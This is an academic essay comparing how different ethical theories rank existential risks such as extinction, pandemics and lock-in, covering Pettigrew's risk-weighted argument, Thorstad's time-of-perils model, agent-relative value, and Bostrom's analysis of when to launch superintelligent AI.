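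Contractualists don't add up value across people. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argued that people who never exist have no complaint about that, so causing extinction is wrong because it harms people who do exist, through early death, pain and the distress of knowing that humanity has no future, among other harms. On this view, Parfit's last step is the smaller one. But contractualism is a theory of which acts are wrong, not of how bad outcomes are, so it can rank an asteroid against a flood only indirectly, through the objections people could raise to a policy of ignoring either.

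The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, values humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for a more just society, the growth of knowledge, the arts, and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end the project, so it ranks very high. But Adams does not measure the loss by counting lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction need not outrank a likely pandemic. He also cares about continuity with the past, so a war that destroyed every library and tradition would do terrible damage to the project even if the survivors had billions of descendants.

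The assumption that lives usually have positive value matters most to people who give priority to preventing suffering. Suppose some future lives are as miserable as the others are happy. If misery and happiness count equally, the future is good on balance if fewer than half of the lives are miserable. If misery counts ten times as much, the limit falls to 1 in 11. If preventing suffering has absolute priority, no amount of happiness can outweigh the misery, and a painless extinction would be an improvement.

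*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) discusses several writers who doubt the value of the future without giving suffering special weight. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Others point to the torment that people inflict on animals and will probably go on inflicting. In the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit said only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. If future lives are bad on balance, the prospect of 10¹⁶ of them would make human survival a catastrophe.

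| Theory | What counts against extinction | Is the step from 99% to 100% the larger? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | All the good lives that would have followed | Yes, if the survivors would probably recover |
| Average and variable-value views | Future lives, mainly if they would raise the average | Usually, if future lives would be well above the average |
| Contractualism | Harm to people who exist | No |
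| Humanity as a shared project | The end of the project | Probably, but by no definite factor |
| Priority to preventing suffering | The suffering that extinction itself causes | It may be an improvement |

Bostrom leaves room for these disagreements, since his definition does not imply that existential catastrophes are bad. He points out that one might even do good by preventing a worse one. For example, a plague might wipe out humanity just before a permanent tyranny would have made everyone's descendants wretched.

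### A cautious ethics may favour extinction

Two people can agree on the value of every outcome and still rank risks in opposite orders if they treat uncertainty differently. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts the total view for the sake of argument and measures the value of four possible futures in years of extraordinarily happy life.

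| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

If we multiply each future's value by its probability, the happy future contributes 10¹⁴ and the miserable one −10¹², so the expected value of survival is strongly positive. A donation that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

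Pettigrew then replaces ordinary averaging with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a cautious person, the theory shrinks the probability of getting *at least* a given amount of value by raising it to a power *k* greater than 1. His example is a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. At *k* = 1.5, the chance of seeing 100 gets a weight of 0.5¹·⁵, or about 0.35, so the gamble is worth about 35 certain species and she takes the 49.

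At the same level of caution, the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30 million, and the weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The happy future now contributes about 3 × 10¹¹, the middling one about 10¹¹ and the miserable one −1.5 × 10¹². On these figures survival is worse than extinction, so a cautious donor should support a charity that works for a painless end to humanity rather than one that tries to prevent extinction. She would rank the long miserable future as the gravest risk.

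The same conclusion may apply to donors who are not cautious themselves. Pettigrew imagines a climber roped to seven others whom she cannot consult. Five of the group would risk serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather go down. He thinks she should lead them down, because a choice that may harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are averse to risk, anyone acting on humanity's behalf may have to be cautious too.

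Pettigrew found that the verdict did not change when he varied the probability of extinction or the effect of the donation. The verdict is much more sensitive to the probability of a miserable future. With *k* at 1.5 and his other figures unchanged, preventing extinction becomes the better choice again if that probability is below about 1 in 24 million. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish 1 in 24 million from 1 in 10 million. The model shows that a cautious ethics can favour extinction, but it gives a cautious person little reason to think that her own ethics does.

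We could also reject Buchak's theory because it violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. We would then have to call the birdwatcher irrational if each new species really is worth the same to her. Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to hasten extinction, and he leaves open which of the premises we should give up.

### How much future there is to lose

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is the number of lives the Earth could support, not the number we should expect. We should expect that many only if we think humanity will last about ten million more centuries, which requires an extinction risk of only about 1 in 10 million per century. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this level of risk. He accepts the total view and ordinary averaging, and challenges only the empirical assumptions.

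In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries including this one, worth *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers the probability of extinction by *fr*, so the cut is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Because *r* cancels out, halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth only *v*, the value of one century.

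We can apply this to Bostrom's example of reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If a billion people are alive at a time, a century contains a billion lives. At a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century secures an expected five billion lives, so the reduction is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. Yet Bostrom himself reports that people who have studied the question typically put this century's risk at 10–20%.

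Growth in the value of later centuries makes reducing risk now more valuable, but less so when the risk is high. Suppose the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%.

The expected future can be enormous despite high risk today only if the danger soon passes. Thorstad calls the claim that it will the *time of perils* hypothesis. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls.

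| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so a safe future afterwards adds very little.

Thorstad finds the usual arguments for the hypothesis weak. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk by so much. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner implies that richer societies may spend enough on safety to bring the risk close to zero. In that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high worry about new technologies. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century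 at 1 in 10,000, against a total risk of 1 in 6. A few nearby colonies might not stop an engineered plague or a hostile AI.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a large omission, because Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilisation to be safe partly because it would have help from superintelligent machines.

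Doubting the hypothesis is also not enough to make extinction a modest risk. Suppose someone gives only a 1% probability to the danger lasting two centuries and then falling to 1 in 10 million per century. If that happens, the cut from 20% to 18% is worth about 160,000 centuries, so the 1% chance alone adds 1,600 centuries to the cut's expected value. To reduce that contribution to a tenth of a century, the value in Thorstad's simplest model, she would need to put the probability below one in a million. His arguments don't justify that much confidence that the hypothesis is false. But her calculation depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and people who distrusted Bostrom's argument on those grounds have the same reason to distrust this one.

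### Permanent losses short of catastrophe

Only *drastic* losses of potential count as existential catastrophes, so a list of existential risks leaves out smaller permanent losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which William MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, gives an example where this matters. In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but permanently reduce diversity and freedom, making the future 5% less valuable.

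If the future is worth *V* when humanity survives without the world government, its expected value is 0.99*V* without that government and 0.95*V* with it. Bostrom's maxipok rule still favours the world government, because that government removes the risk of extinction. In expected value, a 10% chance of permanently losing 5% of the future's value is as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. But an immortal dictator might never learn what is valuable, or might learn it and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up space, and the future could then achieve any fraction of its potential, depending on how much space each group controls.

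Another defence of concentrating on extinction is that value has a ceiling. A society of a hundred billion free and happy people seems nearly as good as any future could be, so perhaps most futures in which humanity survives come close to the maximum. But suffering doesn't seem to have a floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims is far worse. With about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future could then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that future would make survival bad in expectation, so someone who accepted the ceiling would have to consider welcoming extinction.

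The 5% loss matters so much only if it lasts, and no government so far has lasted forever. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways this could change. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking them for changes. Settled star systems may also be so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. MacAskill's side considers this kind of *lock-in* at least as likely this century as extinction. That judgement deserves less confidence than the arithmetic because it concerns technologies and institutions with no precedent.

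Ranking lesser losses also requires a more detailed theory of value. Knowing that the future would be very good on balance can be enough to rank extinction highly, but to compare extinction with the world government, we need to know how much worse a less free and less diverse future would be. If the loss were 0.5% instead of 5%, the world government would be the better choice.

### Rankings with an unstated population theory

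Suppose a foundation says that, ethically, an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is a graver risk than a pandemic with a 10% chance of killing 100 million people. The asteroid is worse by a factor of 1,000 if all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count. But if only the deaths of people now alive count, the expected toll is 8,000 for the asteroid and 10 million for the pandemic, which makes the pandemic worse by a factor of 1,250. Both calculations use the same probabilities, and readers can't tell from the word "ethically" which calculation the foundation used.

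A ranking that claims ethical authority without stating its population theory misuses the normative standard, because it presents one contested answer as if it followed from caring about ethics at all. Leaving out future people without saying so is the same mistake. A health ministry that ranks threats by expected deaths among living citizens takes a side on whether future lives count when it ranks any threat that could end humanity, even if it thinks it is only reporting statistics. Either kind of ranking could be corrected by adding a second column, so that readers can see where extinction ranks when future lives count and when they do not.

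## Ethical values that differ from one judge to another

Defenders of agent-relative value think two people can rightly put the same dangers in opposite orders. They reject the assumption that one standard is right for everybody, which is present even in a ranking with one column that counts future lives and another that ignores them.

### Reasons that belong to particular people

Thomas Nagel began the modern discussion in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by separating reasons that everyone has from reasons that only some people have. He called them "objective" and "subjective". Derek Parfit introduced the terms *agent-neutral* and *agent-relative* in 1984, and Nagel later adopted them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. The newer names are less misleading. A father's reason to save his daughter is his in particular, but it isn't subjective in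 the everyday sense, because he still has it when he is too angry to care about her.

Under Parfit's test, which Hammerton (2020) explains in *Relativized Rankings*, a rule is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same ultimate aim and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Suppose the director of a laboratory that stores deadly viruses has a single safety team. If she keeps it, two other laboratories will each have a leak. If she lends it to them, only hers will leak, and the leak will be as deadly as each of theirs. She should lend the team under the rule "keep the number of leaks as low as possible", which gives everyone the same aim. She should keep it under the rule "don't let your own laboratory leak", which gives each director a different aim.

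A standard can give weight to blame and still be agent-neutral. Gardoni and Murphy's scale ranks a culpable risk above an innocent one for every judge. It would be agent-relative only if the director had to rank a leak that was her own fault above an equally culpable leak that was somebody else's.

Everyday morality seems to contain agent-relative rules. In one of Hammerton's examples, a snake has bitten a man's daughter and two children he doesn't know. He has enough antivenom to save either his daughter, who needs the whole dose, or both of the others, who need half each. Many people think he ought to save his daughter, even though one child would then survive instead of two.

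### Outcomes with more than one value

Nagel and Parfit wrote about reasons and aims, but ranking risks requires values for outcomes. Amartya Sen connected the two in "Rights and Agency" (1982). Consequentialists judge acts by the value of their outcomes, and Hammerton reports that until Sen's article they had assumed that each outcome has the same value for everybody. Sen explored the possibility that each evaluator has a separate ranking of outcomes, but he did not recommend it, as Regan (1983) notes in a reply, *Against Evaluator Relativity*.

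Suppose two ferries carry 40 people each, including crew, and each has a 1% chance of sinking this year and killing everyone aboard. Mara's son works on the north ferry and Piet's daughter works on the south one. If parents ought to count their own child's death as ten deaths, the north ferry's sinking is as bad as 49 deaths relative to Mara and 40 relative to Piet. For the south ferry, the figures are reversed. Mara should therefore rank the north ferry as the greater risk, Piet should rank the south ferry as the greater risk, and a stranger should rank them equally. Each parent can agree that the other's ranking is correct for that parent.

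The extra weight changes the ranking only when the death tolls are close. If the north ferry carried 55 people, its loss would count as 64 deaths for Mara and 55 for Piet. The loss of the south ferry would count as 40 for Mara and 49 for Piet, so both would rank the north ferry first.

"Worse relative to Mara" and "worse for Mara" mean different things. Regan imagines a man who inherits a fortune when his hated uncle dies, just before the uncle would have discovered a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The death is good for the nephew, but that gives him no ethical reason to rank it as a good outcome.

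Mara's ranking doesn't depend on her feelings either. Tilley (2004) discusses a different view, *agent relativism*, on which what a person morally ought to do depends on her desires or interests. On that view, a mother who stopped caring about her son might no longer have to protect him, whereas she would still have to if the extra weight came from being his mother. Sen thought that values that depend on position in this way could be fully objective, because anyone in the same position would have to make the same evaluation.

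This gives us a way to tell a relative ethical ranking from a personal preference. Regan describes a theory that requires Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value energy-intensive activities. That assignment is arbitrary because nothing about the two men explains the difference. Mara's ranking is different because she can describe it as giving priority to one's own child, a rule that Piet can also follow. If someone says that her country's losses rightly count double in her ranking, we can ask whether she accepts that a foreigner should count his own country's losses double. If she doesn't, she needs to explain what is special about her country.

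Partiality towards family makes almost no difference to the ranking of global disasters. Suppose Mara counts each of the hundred people closest to her as a thousand people. This adds about 100,000 to the 8 billion deaths in an extinction, or one part in 80,000. In a pandemic that kills 100 million people at random, the expected addition is proportionally the same, so extinction is still 80 times as bad. Only a very large favoured group, such as a whole generation, could change such a ranking.

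### Whether "worse relative to her" has a clear meaning

Sen compared moral evaluation to looking at a mountain. Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both claims can be objective. Regan accepts this about Everest, because different patterns of light reach the two observers. But when Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and his neighbour Smith are evaluating the same broken leg, and no patterns of "moral light" explain how it could be worse from Jones's position than from Smith's. The closest Regan can come to understanding the idea is that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does.

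Mark Schroeder (2007) raised a related objection in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*. "Good relative to Mara" is a technical phrase, and he asked what it has to do with the ordinary word "good". Suppose a philosopher proposed that everyone should bring about whatever is most "orange-relative-to" them. Nobody would find this attractive, or even know what it meant. If "good-relative-to" is just a label for whatever ranking gives the right answers about what to do, then the proposal that everyone should bring about what is best relative to them is the same theory under a different name.

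The obvious translations into ordinary English don't work. "Good for Mara" fails because parents sometimes have to make sacrifices that are bad for them. "Good from Mara's point of view" fails less obviously. It suggests that to her the north ferry is simply the worse loss, and since Piet's position is exactly parallel, both points of view would be mistaken. Schroeder also denies that Nagel supplied the missing idea, because Nagel distinguished two kinds of *reason* and then spoke of two kinds of *value* without explaining the second distinction.

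Much of the appeal of consequentialism comes from the thought that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Defenders of relative value hoped to keep this thought while allowing a father to save his own child. Schroeder replies that changing the meaning of "best" does not preserve the original thought. An atheist who names his wristwatch "God" can accept the sentence "God exists" without becoming a believer.

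Douglas Portmore responds in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) by doing without relative goodness. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he keeps a separate ranking of outcomes for each evaluator but does not claim that higher-ranked outcomes are better. Such a ranking needs some other basis, and an obvious candidate is what each evaluator has most reason to prefer. Suikkanen (2009), in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to*, tried instead to make sense of relative goodness with the *fitting-attitude* account of value, on which a thing is good if it is fitting to want it. It may be fitting for Mara to want the north ferry saved first and for Piet to want the opposite.

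These replies seem good enough for ranking risks. Mara can say she has more reason to prevent the loss of the north ferry, and Regan concedes something similar about the broken leg.

Agent-relative rankings can also lead people to choices that together produce a worse outcome by everyone's ranking, a problem Parfit emphasised. Suppose Mara's repair crew can lower the north ferry's risk by 0.4 percentage points or the south ferry's by 0.45, while Piet's crew can lower the south ferry's by 0.4 or the north ferry's by 0.45. Each parent should choose their own child's ferry, because 49 × 0.4 is more than 40 × 0.45. Each ferry then has a 0.6% chance of sinking. If each parent had helped the other's child, each ferry would have had a 0.55% chance, which both parents should consider better.

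### Extinction now or later

Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the universe will eventually become too cold for life, so the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later. This raises the question of why it should matter when humanity ends.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argued that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity goes extinct, because some generation has to be the last and will suffer whatever misfortune that involves. But the timing matters a great deal from what he called a generation-centred perspective. He compared imminent extinction to a couple's discovery that they can't have children. People reasonably want successors who will remember them and carry on what they began, though other concerns can outweigh this desire, for example if the successors' lives would be terrible.

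Samuel Scheffler gave our attachments an even larger role in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He thought that if we learned humanity would end soon after our deaths, much of what we do now would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that could not succeed for decades. He also thought that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that we depend on future people to keep what we value going. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) observes that this view favours preserving what we have over developing it. On Scheffler's account, humanity might as well stay the same indefinitely, unless people happen to value progress.

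These attachments presumably weaken with distance. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. He assumes that our projects need support for a substantial but finite time. Scheffler sometimes suggested that they need successors without end. If so, extinction at any date would defeat them, and it is hard to see what we would gain by delaying it.

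Michael Cholbi replied in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (Cholbi 2015) that people without such attachments would have at least as much reason to want humanity to continue. He imagines people who don't see their lives as stories and don't wish for anyone to carry on their values. They could still dread the grief and fear that the last generation would feel, and hope for a longer human future because it would contain more of what is valuable. Cholbi regards time as a space in which good things can happen, with no part of it mattering more than another.

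These people have a reason to care about when humanity ends only if they hope for more value. Some generation will be the last whenever the end comes, so dread of its suffering is a reason to make the end gentle, not to postpone it. The hope for more value depends on the claim that additional good lives make the world better, which Lenman need not accept. Cholbi has shown that concern for the future doesn't require Scheffler's attachments, but he has not shown that people who lack them can have this concern without accepting a population theory much like the total view.

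| Basis of the ranking | Is extinction in 50 years worse than in 5,000 years, judged today? | Would people alive in 5,000 years agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenman's impersonal standpoint | No, if the last generations suffer equally | Yes |
| Attachments, as in Lenman's generation-centred view or Scheffler's | Much worse, because it ends our own projects | No, since the later date would end theirs |
| Cholbi's impersonal reasons | Worse, if the years between would be good on balance | Yes |

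People's attachments to what will outlast them make extinction worse than its death toll alone, but they would have to be very strong to make it as bad as it is on the total view. Suppose that losing everything they hoped would outlast them is as bad for people as dying. Extinction is then 160 times as bad as a pandemic that kills 100 million people, compared with 80 times if we count only deaths. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, extinction is 100 million times as bad as the pandemic. For attachments to match that, the loss would have to be over a million times as bad as death for each of the 8 billion people alive.

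A person can also have the attachment without making an ethical claim. According to Knutzen, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it would be a shame if humanity's "biological and spiritual adventure" stopped before it had finished important business. Bennett considered this a personal preference and didn't think it gave other people a reason to agree. Scheffler, by contrast, treats our concern as a reasonable response to things that matter. An adviser could use the same feeling in a preference standard for Bennett and in a normative standard for Scheffler.

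### People who exist "now"

If people count only those who exist now, their aims differ depending on when they live, because "now" refers to a different date. The rule can seem agent-neutral because everyone alive in 2026 has the same aim under it, and nobody gives extra weight to their own relatives.

Suppose a cheap way of burying waste would kill 1,000 people in 2200, and a safer way would kill 100 people in 2026. A rule that counts only present victims favors the cheap method when applied in 2026 and the safer one when applied in 2200. The rule is agent-neutral but *time-relative*. Hammerton takes a similar example from John Broome, a rule that we must spend everything we have on rescuing currently trapped miners, even if this leaves us unable to rescue a larger number later.

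A rule that counts whoever is alive when the disaster happens gives the same answer whenever the judge lives, so the 1,000 victims count for a judge in 2026 as well. Extinction in 5,000 years is not bad at all if we count only people who exist today, but if we count people alive at the time, it is as bad as extinction today, provided the same number die. The second answer is close to Lenman's from the impersonal standpoint.

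Person-affecting views often also include people who will exist whatever we do. Whether someone belongs to this group depends on the choice in front of us, not on the date. However, Handfield points out that any policy soon begins to affect who meets whom and which children they conceive. After a century or so, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. The 1,000 victims in 2200 would then exist only because of the choice of burial method, so they would not belong to this group. Including the group therefore makes little difference for large decisions with distant effects.

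We might instead count everyone who ever actually lives. If humanity survives, billions of future people will actually live, and survival is better because it includes their happy lives. If humanity dies out, those people never exist and their absence harms no one. Hammerton, following James Dreier, calls this *world-relativity*. He notes that it seems to play no role in deliberation, because our choice settles which world is actual. Someone who has yet to choose can't use it to decide how much effort to spend on preventing extinction.

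Parfit thought a moral theory should treat "I" and "now" alike, since a person deciding what to do is always asking what *I* should do *now*. On this view, an official who refuses to favour her own family should not favour her own century either. Hammerton finds the analogy unconvincing, because we might have separate reasons to be relative about persons but neutral about times, or the reverse. An official who favours her own century but not her own family would still have to give such a reason.

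### Favouring one's own generation

Partiality could be a reason to give people in the distant future less weight. If parents may favour their own children, perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants. Andreas Mogensen examined this idea, which he calls "discounting for kinship", in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). The symbol δ is economists' notation for the rate of pure time preference. Distant people would count for less because our relationship to them is weaker, not because of when they live.

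Parfit objected that special relationships do not permit us to inflict grave harm on outsiders. A government may spend more on its own citizens' health, for example, but that does not entitle it to move a lethal weapons test to another country. Mogensen responds to Parfit's objections and identifies several limitations of discounting for kinship. He argues that these limitations largely disappear when the global community is deciding, as it does about climate change. Decisions about extinction risk seem to be of that kind.

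Even so, partiality is a poor match for a constant discount rate. At 1% a year, a person living 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a person today, and the fraction keeps shrinking. Partiality gives extra weight to people close to us, but strangers still count for something. The discount should therefore stop at the weight we owe a stranger.

The lowest weight a judge gives future people makes a large difference to the ranking. Partiality toward present people matters most if the judge already expects a short future. If future people never count for less than a thousandth as much as we do, 10¹⁶ future lives still count as 10¹³, over a thousand times the present population, so extinction stays far above any ordinary disaster. But if the risk of extinction remains at 20% a century, Thorstad's model gives about five billion expected lives instead. Counting each as a tenth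 reduces them to half a billion, much less than the 8 billion people who would die in an extinction today.

A ranking of this kind must also specify the date at which the judgment is made. People today might give equal weight to those who will live in 2200 and 2300 because they have little connection with either group. By 2190, their descendants would care more about the people of 2200 and could abandon a fund that our generation had set up to protect both.

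### If ethics depends on attitudes

An ethically warranted ranking, whether for one judge or for everyone, seems to need something that warrants it. If there are no ethical facts apart from people's attitudes, a normative standard might be just another utility function, that of an idealised agent instead of a real one. That depends on what ethical judgements are about.

*Realists* hold that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so everyone alive could be wrong about how bad extinction is. On this view, an ethical ranking is not anyone's utility function, although it may have the same mathematical form. Some kinds of realism make relative value harder to accept. G. E. Moore thought goodness was a basic property that we cannot analyse, and Hammerton remarks that it is hard to see why such a property would vary from one agent to another. A realist who thinks that value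 is what it is fitting to want can accept that what is fitting for Mara to want may differ from what is fitting for Piet to want. Realism leaves the most room for error but provides no way to discover our errors, so realists have to rely on arguments and considered judgements as other people do.

On an *ideal-adviser* theory, the best outcome is the one someone would prefer under improved conditions. In the version Hammerton discusses, which draws on Michael Smith's work, judging one outcome better than another means judging that you would prefer it if your preferences were as informed, coherent and unified as possible. Suppose the banker, who considers extinction 20 times as bad as 100 million deaths, has never thought about future generations. If she would raise the factor to 10,000 after learning and thinking more, then 10,000 is the ethical figure for her and 20 is a mistake. Provided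 her improved preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the normative standard is an idealised agent's utility function, but it differs from the one an adviser would infer from her present choices.

The historian's ideal preferences might be the same as the banker's. If everyone's ideal preferences were the same, there would be one correct ranking, even though each person's standard would be defined by her own preferences. Hammerton calls such a theory agent-relative only in a weak sense. If ideal preferences differ, different rankings are correct for different people.

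Information and coherence are probably not enough to make people's values converge. David Hume remarked that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Someone with that preference might know all the facts and be perfectly consistent. We could rule him out by requiring the ideal adviser to be impartial, but then we would need an ethical argument for impartiality. *Value and the Right Kind of Reason* (Schroeder 2008) explains that philosophers who equate the good with the desirable mean what people *ought* to desire, and that critics accused John Stuart Mill of confusing this with what people can desire. An ideal-adviser theory faces a version of this difficulty, because it has to explain why people ought to want what they would want after reflection.

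*Expressivists* think that calling extinction the gravest risk expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. On this view, an ethical ranking is still more than a list of preferences, because expressing an attitude is different from reporting one. Suppose a woman says extinction would be terrible because of the lives it would prevent, and we ask whether it would still be terrible if she took a pill that removed her concern for future people. If she were using her preferences as the standard, she would have to say that the pill would make extinction less bad. If she is an expressivist, she can say it would be just as bad, because she is judging the imagined case with the concern she has now. She can also admit that she may be mistaken, meaning that she might come to see her present attitudes as ignorant or badly thought out.

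Relativists about value try to take a position between these, in which an evaluation can be true by one standard and false by another. This position is hard to keep separate from expressivism. *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021) argues that relativists can and must stop treating evaluative language as representing facts, and that their view then has no distinctive advantage over its rivals.

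| | How could a decision maker be wrong about the badness of extinction? | If two informed, coherent people still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | By misjudging its actual value | At most one is right, unless value is agent-relative |
| Ideal-adviser theory | By preferring what she would not prefer after ideal reflection | Each may be right relative to herself |
| Expressivism | By having attitudes that we, or she on reflection, would reject | Each can call the other wrong, but no independent fact settles it |

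Preferences and ethics are closest on an ideal-adviser theory in which different people's ideal advisers need not agree. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the head of a company would accept a 30% risk of extinction for faster growth. If he is already informed and coherent, what he prefers may also be what is ethically best relative to him. On the usual form of agent-relative consequentialism, as Hammerton describes it, we must judge a person's acts by the values relative to that person. The rest of humanity could then be right to stop him, but would have to admit that he was right to go ahead. A defender of the ideal-adviser theory could avoid this conclusion by showing that someone with ideal preferences would refuse the gamble, but information and coherence alone do not seem enough to guarantee that.

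## One risk under two standards: when to build superintelligent AI

Nick Bostrom has twice asked how fast humanity should develop its most powerful technologies. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he worked mainly from the total view and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people who already exist and found that they would often do well to accept a high risk of extinction. He gives no exact definition of superintelligence, but he roughly means AI far more capable than people.

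Both standards are normative, and they differ only in whether they count everyone who might ever live or only the people alive when the judgement is made.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

The 2003 paper begins by estimating how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Our galactic supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. At a century per life, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives. A total utilitarian therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

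But extinction loses the same stream of lives permanently. Suppose the stream would last a billion years. Starting it *D* years late loses a fraction *D*/10⁹ of the total, while raising the probability that it ever starts by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total. The loss and the gain are equal when *D* is 10 million. Bostrom says "over 10 million", since galaxies last for billions of years. The result doesn't depend on the number of people per star, so a reader who finds 10¹⁰ absurd can use 10 instead.

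The exchange rate depends on counting later years as much as earlier ones. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, each year of delay removes about 1% of the value of everything that follows, so a percentage point of safety is worth about one year of delay.

In 2003, Bostrom also considered a person-affecting utilitarian. If nobody alive would live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living. He judged this loss broadly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. However, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of life-extending technology arriving in time for some of those people below about 1%. To benefit, they would have to live until it arrived, so a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the danger that moving too fast poses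 to humanity against the danger of people dying of old age first. The 2026 paper works out that balance.

### Now or never

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy compared with never launching when

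(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If success would only give people 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

The general rule uses the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, *m*₀, and after a successful launch, *m*₁. At a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. Writing *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the quality of life before and after, launching is better when (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or

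*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that Bostrom gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years on a podcast and suggested it might be a conservative lower bound. It adds that he has no clinical evidence for such lifespans. The exact number matters little, since the limit is still 90% if people would live for 400 years. Whether everyone would get the treatment matters more. If only one person in ten did, the other nine would share the risk and gain no extra years, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77%.

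Counting only existing people changes which danger ranks first. Compared with a successful launch, the average person loses 1,400 years of life if humanity goes extinct and 1,360 if superintelligence is never launched. On this standard, failing to cure ageing is almost as bad as extinction, and far more likely if only superintelligence can provide the cure. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about whether to have a dangerous operation. This comparison suits a standard that counts only existing people, since they will all die otherwise. On the total view, the patient is humanity, which doesn't die of old age because new people replace those who die.

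Curing ageing does not change how extinction compares with a smaller disaster. Extinction is still 80 times as bad as a pandemic that kills 100 million people of average age, whether each victim loses 40 years or 1,400. The actuary's factor was also 80, and the total view's factor of 100 million is 1.25 million times as large.

If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a total utilitarian might accept even more risk than existing people would. Bostrom earlier estimated that settling space and running minds on computers would raise the number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to at least 10⁵². If humanity needed superintelligence to reach that larger future, launching would be better by the utilitarian standard unless catastrophe were almost certain. When humanity can wait, the two standards lead to different choices.

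### Impatience and caution

The 97% limit holds if a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. To discount future years at a rate of pure time preference ρ, one adds ρ to both yearly risks of death. If ρ is 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 years and one of 40 years is worth 18.2, so the limit falls to 44%.

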